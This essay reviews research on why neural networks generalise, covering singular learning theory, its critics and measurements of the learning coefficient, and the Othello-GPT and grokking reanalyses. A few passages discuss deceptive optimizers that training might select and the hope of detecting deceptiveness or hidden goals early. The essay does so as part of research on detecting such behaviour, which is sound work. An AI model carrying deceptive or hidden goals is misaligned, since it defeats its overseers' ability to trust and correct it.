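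This makes it more than a new name, but it fails for many real networks. Another forum writer soon objected that models of this kind can't learn features, and so can't explain why a network trained on one task adapts quickly to another. A commenter described experiments in which the approximation did almost as well as ordinary networks on handwritten digits, but fell 13% behind on a harder set of images and 18% behind on part of ImageNet. A commenter under *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a 2023 post, doubted that the approximation applied to the latest language models.

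Later theory supports the same conclusion. Göring, London and colleagues report in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that neural networks can outperform methods with fixed features by orders of magnitude, and they attribute this to feature learning. Wilson also thinks learned features account for most of the difference between neural networks and other models. In Tanishq Kumar and colleagues' account of grokking, Wentworth's version fits the "lazy" phase but not the "rich" phase, in which the network generalises.

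Wentworth cared about the hypothesis because it describes training as selecting a solution instead of building one. Evolution took a long time to produce anything that pursued goals, but if training only selects, a deceptive optimizer could be among the options from the start. Developers then could not count on catching it while it was still half-built. Abram Demski had raised a similar worry about the original hypothesis.

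This inference is weak even if the approximation holds. The tangent space of a very wide network contains functions that fit almost any labels, including random ones, so the presence of a dangerous function is little evidence that training would produce it. Before training, the function is also only a possible setting of the weights, and no part of the network computes it.

The competition between frequencies in modular addition is closer to a real lottery, because the random starting weights largely decide which frequency dominates each neuron. But the winning frequency is a feature that grows during training, which Wentworth's approximation doesn't allow for.

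## Does singular learning theory explain why networks generalise, or redescribe it?

Singular learning theory explains how a network with more weights than training examples can generalise at all, but not why the functions that real networks favour tend to be the right ones for real data. People on the forums argued over how much Sumio Watanabe's theorems explain about neural networks, though nobody disputed the theorems themselves. The theory's best-known defender ended up agreeing with much of the criticism.

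### Counting the weights that matter

Different settings of a network's weights can give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. Much of classical statistics assumes that each function has only one setting, and models that break this assumption are called singular. The mathematician Daniel Murfet says in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that Watanabe and his collaborators have worked on these models for about 20 years.

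The central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's own. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a factor that changes slowly. If the loss is $w^2$, the qualifying weights lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so λ is 1/2. If the data pin down $d$ weights in this way, λ is $d/2$.

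*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss $(u+v)^2$. It has two weights, but λ is still 1/2, because raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. A weight whose loss rises only as $u^4$ adds 1/4 to λ, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing. So λ is half an effective number of parameters, which can be far below the actual number. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ separately for each solution a network might reach.

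### Why more data can change the preferred solution

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and updates it according to how well that setting predicts the data. After $n$ examples, a solution with average loss $L$ keeps a factor of $e^{-nL}$. Only settings within about $1/n$ of its loss remain competitive, and their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Multiplying the two factors and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

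$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

The learner selects the solution with the lowest free energy, which is the sum of an error term and a complexity term. The error term grows faster as data increases, so the learner eventually selects the more accurate solution, but with little data it can select a simpler solution over one that fits better.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, give exact values for a small network that has to squeeze six inputs through two numbers. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon and ignores the sixth. It has $\lambda = 7$ and $L = 0.06874$. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with $\lambda = 8.5$ and $L = 0.04819$. The hexagon pins down three more parameters, which adds 3/2 to λ. Leaving out the smaller terms in the formula, the free energies are:

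| Examples | Pentagon | Hexagon | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1 | 44.0 | 128 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 300 | 60.5 | 62.9 | 11 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 | Even |
| 600 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 15 to 1 for the hexagon |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 | About 27,000 to 1 for the hexagon |

The preference switches from one solution to the other over a fairly narrow range of $n$, and this is what the theory means by a phase change. (A variant of the pentagon has the hexagon's λ but a higher loss, so on this formula the learner never prefers it.)

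The formula also says how well the learner generalises. One more example raises the free energy by the learner's loss in predicting that example, which is roughly

$$F_{n+1} - F_n \approx L + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and 1,000 training examples. If the data determined every weight, λ would be 5,000 and the formula would give an excess loss of 5,000/1,000 = 5, which is very high. If λ is only 50, the excess is 0.05. So even a very large network can generalise well if its λ is small. The formula is mathematically derived, and it replaces the classical Bayesian information criterion, which always uses $\lambda = d/2$, where $d$ is the number of weights.

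### What forum writers hoped for

Jesse Hoogland wrote *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023) in a training programme, with Evan Hubinger as mentor. The "trick" is that a network's effective number of parameters can change as it learns. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Hoogland argued that this freedom leads networks to learn simpler functions, and hoped that singular learning theory might eventually explain how performance improves with scale.

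That July, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet et al., 2023) turned the theory into a research programme. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training, instead of only taking apart the finished network. It relies on a conjecture that most of the sudden changes people see during training are phase changes in Watanabe's sense.

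Alignment researchers hoped the theory would help them detect dangerous capabilities early. If λ changes when a new structure forms, developers could learn when and where to look inside a network, and perhaps stop training before it acquired a capability such as deceptiveness. LessWrong's page on *Developmental Interpretability* describes the aim as building tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing" the sudden onset of such capabilities. Hoogland now directs Timaeus, which researches applications of the theory.

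The conjecture goes well beyond the theorems. In the pentagon example, the preference changes as the learner sees more data, whereas a network usually trains on a fixed dataset and changes as training continues. The two kinds of change could be related, because both depend on the shape of the loss, but Watanabe's formula doesn't include training time.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain generalisation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

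1. A large network can express many functions that fit its training data, and most of them generalise badly.
2. So its success must come from a bias towards simple functions.
3. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with low λ.
4. But λ depends on how the model turns weights into functions, and a low λ can go with a complicated function.
5. So the theory explains the success of neural networks only if someone also shows that their low-λ functions are simple ones, of the kind that occur in the world.

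For step 4, Skalse described a model that learns polynomials. The coefficient of $x^4$ is a single weight, the coefficient of $x^3$ is a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant, which is a product of five weights. Skalse claimed that $x^4$ has the lowest λ among the functions that fit a data point at (1, 1), although a constant is the simplest.

The example isn't quite right. Whichever function is the true one, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is always 5/2, and $x^4$ has an advantage only in a smaller term of the free energy. The model $f(x) = ax^4 + b^3$ does support the point. When the true function is the constant 1, λ is 1. When it is $x^4$, the best $b$ is zero and the loss rises only as $b^6$, so λ is $1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3$. A Bayesian using this model therefore treats $x^4$ as simpler than the constant 1.

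Skalse also objected that the theory concerns the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation. Dmitry Vaintrob's forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the related complaint that, with finite data, the errors in the approximation can be very large for networks with many weights.

A more familiar objection is that networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Skalse rejected it, arguing that the two give similar results in practice, but Hoogland had earlier called it "my overall biggest source of doubt". One commenter on Skalse's post thought the difference mattered more than many people realised, because networks that could learn modular addition sometimes just memorise it.

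### The replies

Murfet replied that the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. It only reduces that second question to why networks have low λ on such data. Skalse answered that this was "basically exactly what my criticism of SLT is".

Murfet also accepted that forum posts had led some readers to think the theory showed more than it did, and instead saw its value in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure". Skalse thought it might well help with that. The remaining claim is much smaller than the title of Hoogland's essay suggests, although the essay lists many of the obstacles.

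Two other replies tried to connect low λ with simple functions in real networks. One considered a network whose output is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can vary without changing the function. A simpler line therefore leaves more weights free to vary. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but pointed out that it depends on how they turn weights into functions.

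The other reply used an example in which a network with three neurons generates the data and a network with four learns it. The second network has a spare neuron, which gives it extra ways to change its weights without increasing the loss, so λ is lower than if the data had required all four. This comes closest to explaining why λ should be low on real data. But it assumes that small networks describe the world well, and Skalse had complained that the theory leaves this assumption out.

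### Networks as Bayesian samplers

Skalse preferred an explanation developed with Chris Mingard and colleagues, which doesn't use λ. It combines two claims. If someone picks a network's weights at random, simple functions come up far more often than complicated ones. And training finds a function about as often as random picking would, if one kept only the picks that fit the data:

$$P(f \mid \text{data}) \approx \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits the data}} P(g)}.$$

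Suppose two functions fit the training data, and random weights produce the simple one once in a thousand tries and the complicated one once in ten million. Training should then find the simple function about 10,000 times as often. Andrew Gordon Wilson cites experiments with randomly chosen weights as evidence against the importance of gradient descent, and those experiments are consistent with this account.

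Skalse argued that fixing Watanabe's explanation would require assuming that networks are biased towards simple functions, and that this assumption explains generalisation without λ. This is a good argument about generalisation, because the sampling account deals directly with functions.

However, a commenter pointed out that this account has a similar gap. A standard result in information theory implies that almost any simple rule for turning random weights into functions must make complicated functions rare. This is true even of polynomials, which can generalise badly, so the first claim doesn't show what is special about neural networks. The commenter thought the real question was why networks give reasonable probability to so many useful simple functions, when other models miss more of them. Neither account answers that. The second claim also remains a hypothesis. Wang and Murfet (2026)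 say this in *Patterning* about the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, which their own work assumes.

### Measuring λ

Researchers can calculate λ exactly for only a few types of network, such as those without nonlinear neurons. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives limits for slightly more realistic ones. For everything else they estimate it:

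$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*) \right).$$

To estimate the local learning coefficient, a program starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and takes noisy gradient steps near them. The estimate is the average rise in training loss, multiplied by the number of examples $n$ and by $\beta$, a setting that controls how far the loss may rise. For the loss $w^2$, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the formula gives the correct value, 1/2.

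Hoogland and colleagues used this estimate on small transformers, including one with two attention layers and three million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on ordinary text. Liam Carroll, a co-author, reports that the ability to learn from context emerged in separate stages, which they could find from the shape of the loss alone. This is an advantage over Nanda's progress measures, which required knowing the network's algorithm in advance. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) extended the method to individual attention heads. But detecting a new stage is easier than predicting when it will begin or which ability the network will gain.

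### Modular addition

Grokking seems like an ideal case for the theory, since the network appears to replace a complicated solution with a simpler one. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 53, with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs. They repeated the run with 100 random starting points and estimated λ using only the training data. While training accuracy stayed flat, λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums rose.

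This is what we would expect if the network moves from a high-λ solution that memorises to a low-λ one that generalises. But an ordinary measure of curvature, the average steepness of the loss around the solution, also peaked before the network generalised and then fell. The two measures diverged only afterwards, when λ kept falling and the curvature rose. The data from the period when grokking happens therefore barely help us decide whether λ or curvature matters.

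The theoretical half of the study is weaker still as support for the ordering. For a network of width $K$ and modulus $p$, Cullen and colleagues derive

$$\lambda_{\text{memorising}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}pK, \qquad \lambda_{\text{generalising}} = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p - 1).$$

With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the formulas give λ a limit of 27,136 for memorising and a value of 80,896 for generalising, although λ should be lower for generalising if it falls during grokking. The two formulas aren't strictly comparable, because the memorising one treats the network's first layer as fixed, and the generalising one can be too high if many neurons duplicate each other. Measurements confirmed that the final λ grows in proportion to both $p$ and $K$. But the formulas don't predict that λ falls during grokking, and the evidence for that fall comes from the measured curves.

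Cullen and colleagues say that the theory ranks solutions but doesn't determine when gradient descent will move between them. It therefore can't explain the delay, but it defines more generally what makes the final solution simpler, which Varma and colleagues had expressed in terms of weight norms.

### Larger language models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for the open Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared it with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher λ were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

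This is a useful check because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. It also connects λ to description length, but that doesn't answer Skalse's question of why the model's implicit bias suits the world. The description length depends on that same bias, since the proof gives shorter codes to functions that are "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias".

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published a much more detailed test on the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. They gave it strings of nested brackets and used interventions to identify 26 components, out of its 144 attention heads and MLP layers, that help it choose the right closing bracket. They then measured the shape of the loss around every component at 154 points in training.

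In the finished model, the estimate of λ for each component correlated fairly well with how much removing that component changed the predictions (a rank correlation of 0.64). On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's curvature also tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the importance of the median component instead. So most of the correlation during training reflected a trend across the whole model, and would be little help in finding the particular component behind a new capability.

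Ji and colleagues also found that the noisy steps in the usual estimation method moved each weight by several times its typical size. This was far enough to change the model's predictions, so the method was no longer measuring the area around the trained solution. When they kept to the region where predictions stayed the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, with a typical correction of 0.032% at one setting. The estimates for large models may still be useful, as the compression results suggest, but it is doubtful that they measure the degeneracy that distinguishes Watanabe's theory from older ones.

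### Changing what a network learns

Wang and Murfet provide the best evidence that the theory can do more than describe. They calculate how much the shape of the loss would change if a training example counted for more, and use the results to choose examples that should push training in a desired direction.

They tried this first on induction heads, in the same three-million-parameter transformer. Their calculation picked out tokens that continue a phrase from earlier in the text, and they trained four models at each of several weightings of these tokens. With no weight on them, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and models often had three instead of one or two. The result is weak evidence for this theory, because any theory would predict that a network won't learn a skill it gets no practice in, but finding the right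 tokens automatically was an achievement.

Their other experiment is a better test. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, but left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could get all its training examples right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. If two solutions have zero loss, the free energy formula gives odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ in favour of the one with lower λ, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are a million to one.

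Wang and Murfet made two new training sets, each designed to raise λ for one of the rules. They trained 100 networks on each set and tested them on the strings they had left out, which only the nesting rule gets right.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are almost nested | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
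| Extra strings with almost equal counts | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

The first prediction was correct, and all 100 networks learned to count. This is impressive because both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the new data gave no direct evidence against either rule. In the other case, accuracy moved in the intended direction but λ didn't change as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for their approximation to hold.

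Both times, the measured λ shifted in favour of the rule that became more common, even though the networks learned by ordinary gradient descent. Two shifts are limited evidence, but they support using λ to predict which of two known solutions a network will tend to learn. Using λ to detect a hidden goal would be harder, because Wang and Murfet already had examples of networks that had learned each rule.

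## Did the alignment ideas or the research method do the work?

The explanations in the Othello and grokking reanalyses came mostly from the research method, and neither depends on an idea from alignment theory. Alignment mainly gave people a reason to study the internals of small networks and attracted funding for that work.

Forum researchers brought a motive, a vocabulary and a method, which are easy to confuse because they arrived together. The researchers wanted to make AI systems safe, used terms such as "mesa-optimization" and "inner alignment", and reverse-engineered networks, with interventions to check the results. But someone could reverse-engineer a network out of curiosity, or call it a mesa-optimizer without examining its internals.

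### The results without alignment terms

Both results pass the substitution test, because they and all the experiments on these networks make sense without any mention of goals, deception or safety. In Othello-GPT, each square has a direction in the activations that separates the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Adding a multiple of this direction changes the predicted moves to match a board where that square's disc has switched sides. The grokking network scores each possible answer with a sum of cosines, and the weights that produce this sum develop long before test performance improves.

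In the published Othello paper, Nanda and colleagues mention in their review of related work that mechanistic interpretability has the broader goal of checking that models behave as researchers intended. Otherwise, they use almost no language from alignment.

The forum reading of meta-reinforcement learning fares worse. Adam Scholl's post reports that a recurrent network kept learning after researchers froze its weights, a result they had already published. The post's new claim came from the alignment theory of "mesa-optimizers", and the evidence didn't support that claim.

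### Where the linear representation hypothesis came from

Some of interpretability's own vocabulary is harder to remove. "Circuit" can be replaced by "part of a network" with little loss of meaning, but the linear representation hypothesis is a substantive claim, and Nanda used it to predict what he would find in Othello-GPT.

The hypothesis comes from language research. The published Othello paper credits it to Tomáš Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig, who studied networks that represent each word as a vector. In 2013 they showed that simple arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies:

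$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}.$$

If a vector's first coordinate stands for royalty and its second for gender, then "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, −1). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (1, −1), which is where "queen" should be. Andrew Lee's edits to Othello-GPT work the same way, but with a direction for "mine" instead of gender.

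*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two researchers from the older academic community, traces this kind of vector arithmetic to research on word meaning from 2009 to 2012. Critics soon found that some interesting properties of word vectors had little to do with how a model behaved, and that the vectors' geometry often reflected how common a word was more than what it meant. These are good reasons to test a direction by intervening on it, as the Othello researchers did.

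Many of the tools also came from academic research. Language researchers were using probes by 2016. Nanda found the revealing neuron in Othello-GPT through activation patching. In his guide to the field, he credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Chris Olah's group, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, introduced the aim of reverse-engineering whole algorithms. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this research from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the approach was new in computer vision but continued existing work in language research.

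### Which later work was independent

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, the physicist Gromov (2023) wrote down weights that solve modular addition, without training a network. This is the clearest evidence that modular addition doesn't need an alignment framework.

The network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their inputs. For inputs $n$ and $m$ and modulus $p$, neuron $k$ receives $\cos A + \cos B$, where

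$$A = \frac{2\pi k n}{p} + \varphi_1, \qquad B = \frac{2\pi k m}{p} + \varphi_2.$$

The phases $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ say where each wave starts, and differ from neuron to neuron. Squaring gives

$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

The useful term is $\cos(A+B)$, because it depends on $n + m$. For each possible answer $q$, the output layer multiplies the result by another wave, $\cos(2\pi kq/p + \varphi_3)$. If $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$, the phases cancel and the product contains

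$$\tfrac12\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(n+m-q)\right).$$

When $q$ is the right answer, this term has its maximum value in every neuron, so the contributions add up. The unwanted terms still have random phases, so they nearly cancel across many neurons. The solution therefore gets more accurate as the network gets wider.

This is the same sum of cosines that Nanda found, but it uses every frequency instead of five. Gromov then trained networks with both plain gradient descent and AdamW, and found that their phases approximately satisfied the same condition.

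The formula also covers tasks that nobody had to reverse-engineer separately. Replacing $n$ with $n^2$ and $m$ with $m^2$ in the first layer gives a network that computes $n^2 + m^2$ with perfect accuracy. For $(n+m)^2$, the same approach gets only about half the answers right, because a square usually has two roots in modular arithmetic. Gromov had no such formula for multiplication, although networks can learn to multiply.

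Gromov also borrowed a measure from physics to follow the waves as they form. For each neuron, the strengths of the different frequencies are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and then their fourth powers are summed. The result is 1 if the neuron uses a single frequency and $1/D$ if it uses $D$ frequencies equally. The average across neurons rose from the start of training, and rose faster around the time of grokking. Unlike the main progress measures of Nanda's group, this one doesn't require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, though it does rely on the assumption that the solution consists of waves.

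However, Gromov's paper doesn't count as an independent discovery. It appeared in January 2023, five months after Nanda and Lieberum's forum post on grokking, and cites that post for the claim that people can reverse-engineer the algorithm a network learns. It also corrects the post, which Gromov read as claiming that grokking requires regularisation. Gromov produced grokking without any regularisation.

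Some evidence suggests that others worked on grokking independently. Power and colleagues had plotted the circles in January 2022, and Nanda mentioned that a friend had separately come up with the addition algorithm. In July 2022, a month before the forum post, Boaz Barak and colleagues published a study of a different task, in which a network must find which bits in a long string determine the answer. According to Gromov's summary, they attributed the late improvement to the steady strengthening of information already present in the first gradients, rather than to a random search. Nanda and Lieberum reached a similar conclusion about modular addition.

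Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) wrote the main follow-up on Othello, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They trained networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked on every network.

But the smallest networks didn't seem to use what the probes found. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board in a one-layer network, its predictions didn't change as they should have. The edits did work in a network with four layers and one head. In the eight-layer network, they worked best in the middle layers and had little effect in the last two, even though the probes were still near their peak accuracy there. This adds to the linear account by showing that a network can contain a readable board without using it. The comparison averaged over only 50 games,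 so it's uncertain exactly where the edits stop working.

This study wasn't independent either. It appeared in October 2023, seven months after Nanda's post, and thanks Nanda and Kenneth Li for releasing their models. It describes the post as finding a linear encoding "albeit without an interpretable representation". The quoted part is wrong, because the post's central claim was that the network represents "my colour".

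| Work | Date | Relation to the forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Mikolov and colleagues on word vectors | 2013 | Source of the linear hypothesis |
| Barak and colleagues on hidden progress | July 2022 | Earlier and independent |
| Forum post on grokking | August 2022 | – |
| Gromov | January 2023 | Cites the grokking post |
| Forum post on Othello | March 2023 | – |
| Hazineh and colleagues | October 2023 | Cites the Othello post |

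So the ideas weren't specific to the forums, but forum researchers still reached the main results first. Nobody on this list published the "mine" and "theirs" account of Othello-GPT before Nanda.

### What Nanda's framework contributed

Nanda himself gives the framework more credit. He says he looked at Othello-GPT because something about the original result "felt off". The linear probes had failed, which seemed to contradict his framework and gave him a reason to look again at a network that Li and colleagues had already studied.

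The speed of the work also suggests that Nanda knew what to look for. He got the main results in about 20 hours over a weekend, mostly with standard tools, though the write-up took another month of his spare time. But this is a single success, and when a reader praised the approach, Nanda replied that he had since tried similar experiments "with much less success". He also relied on the trained network, data and code that Li's group had released.

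In the published paper's acknowledgements, however, Nanda and colleagues thank Olah for pointing out what the results implied for the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis may have shaped Nanda's expectations from the start, but he seems to have recognised some of the results' importance for it only afterwards.

The framework's role was more mixed for grokking. Nanda correctly expected grokking on other tasks because he thought it was related to phase changes, an idea that drew on research on induction heads. But he later wrote that he had "semi-accidentally" picked a good problem, one that people already cared about and whose network was unusually easy to interpret. The framework also didn't predict that the network would add numbers with waves.

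In both cases, the useful predictions came from ideas about how networks compute, not from theories about the goals advanced AI systems might have. Concern about AI safety helped less directly, through training and funding. Nanda had learned the method on Anthropic's interpretability team, and a grant programme run by FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, supported his research on grokking. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. They also describe a training programme for alignment researchers as a major way into the field. Without this support, fewer people would probably have spent months studying networks that add two numbers, though Gromov's work suggests that somebody would have.

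### Toy problems and isolation

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher working on interpretability and adversarial attacks, made the best-known criticism from within the forums. In his twelve-part "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", which he discussed on the AXRP podcast in May 2023, he argued that most interpretability research wasn't very productive and that engineers working on real alignment problems rarely used its tools.

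Casper, who posts as scasper, argued that turning a network into a readable program resembles three existing areas of computer science: program synthesis (writing a program to meet a specification), program induction (inferring one from examples) and translation between programming languages. He thought safety researchers had failed to see this and had done "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems" as a result. He doubted that people solving small cases by hand would learn much that helped with large ones.

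Casper thought that safety researchers were isolated and had renamed ideas from earlier research, which left newcomers confused about the literature. His example was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

One commenter replied that "renaming" was much too strong a word for this work, and that the link to program synthesis was possible but far from obvious. The commenter added that in many sciences, solving toy problems has led to theories that later helped with real ones. Casper accepted that a new framing can be productive, but didn't think this justified doing redundant work in isolation.

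The argument about toy problems has held up fairly well for grokking. Nanda agreed that his techniques were specific to modular addition, and by the time of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he no longer hoped that mechanistic interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. Some later research on Othello-GPT also moved in the direction Casper wanted by using decision trees to infer rules for neurons automatically. Even *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an academic defence of the field, recommends studying "problems that really matter" over toy problems chosen to show off a method. But this criticism is about how useful the results are, and it gives no reason to doubt the explanations of the two small networks.

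### A method or a community?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that "mechanistic interpretability" now has four meanings. It can mean research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, any research that describes a network's internals, research by a particular community, or all interpretability research.

The Othello and grokking reanalyses are mechanistic in all four senses. Gromov's paper is mechanistic in some senses but not others, because it describes a network's internals in detail but came from outside the community. Some researchers prefer a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The grokking account comes close to meeting it, but the Othello account doesn't, because nobody has fully explained how the network works out who owns each disc.

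Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many academics who studied language models didn't know this research existed. When they came across it, some complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing probes and ignoring about five years of earlier work.

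This isolation delayed a basic check. Academic researchers had been criticising probing studies for weak baselines since at least 2019, but nobody measured how much of the Othello board could be predicted from simple features of the move list until Garg did so in October 2026. The linear account passed that test easily, but earlier readers couldn't have known that it would.

The Othello paper is a partial exception, because the published result owes a good deal to academic researchers as well as to the forum post. Lee and Wattenberg were both at universities, and the three authors presented the work at BlackboxNLP, the older community's main workshop. They compared their probes with an untrained network and with simple guessing, and discussed the standard criticisms of probing in an appendix. Lee also discovered the "flipped" direction, how the network tracks empty squares, and the late-game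 shortcuts.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They also say that research on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

### What peer review changed

Nanda thought peer review made his grokking research clearer and better, though it meant moving some speculation to an appendix. He credited most of the improvement to his co-author Lawrence Chan, who did almost all the work of adapting the research to academic conventions.

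Nanda also thought the paper made the work look more legitimate and made it easier to cite. But he thought formal publication accounted for less than half of the paper's benefit in attracting people to the field, and that going viral on Twitter mattered much more.

The Othello paper improved on the post mainly by systematically testing the edits, the weakest part of the post. Nanda calls the paper more rigorous than the post, but "much terser and less fun". The post explains how he found the result, including his wrong turns, so it is more useful to someone who wants to learn the method.

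### How later researchers cite the reanalyses

Recent papers mostly treat both reanalyses as findings about neural networks. Researchers who study Othello-GPT now start with "mine" and "theirs" as the natural labels, and those who study modular addition start by describing the network's computation in terms of waves. Gromov's paper is now part of the same literature, and *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) cites it alongside other academic studies of grokking.

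Philosophers use the results in a similar way. Freeborn uses modular addition and Othello as two of his four examples of what it would mean for a network to understand something. He trained his own small transformer on addition modulo 113 and saw it grok, with its scores concentrated on a few frequencies. He treats this as a clear case of a network moving from memorising to understanding, and describes Nanda's Othello result as a change of variables. He mentions the need to govern AI responsibly, but his argument doesn't depend on any theory of alignment.

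Freeborn also repeats a mistake about grokking. He cites Power and colleagues for the claim that without weight decay the network would go on memorising indefinitely, but their best-known run showed grokking without weight decay.

The method is also taught in a graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which has a chapter on mechanistic interpretability. The chapter covers induction heads, activation patching and the logit lens, a way to read a model's predictions partway through its layers. The logit lens first appeared in a 2020 LessWrong post by the user nostalgebraist.

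The two communities have also become harder to tell apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, including Nanda, Wattenberg and Casper.
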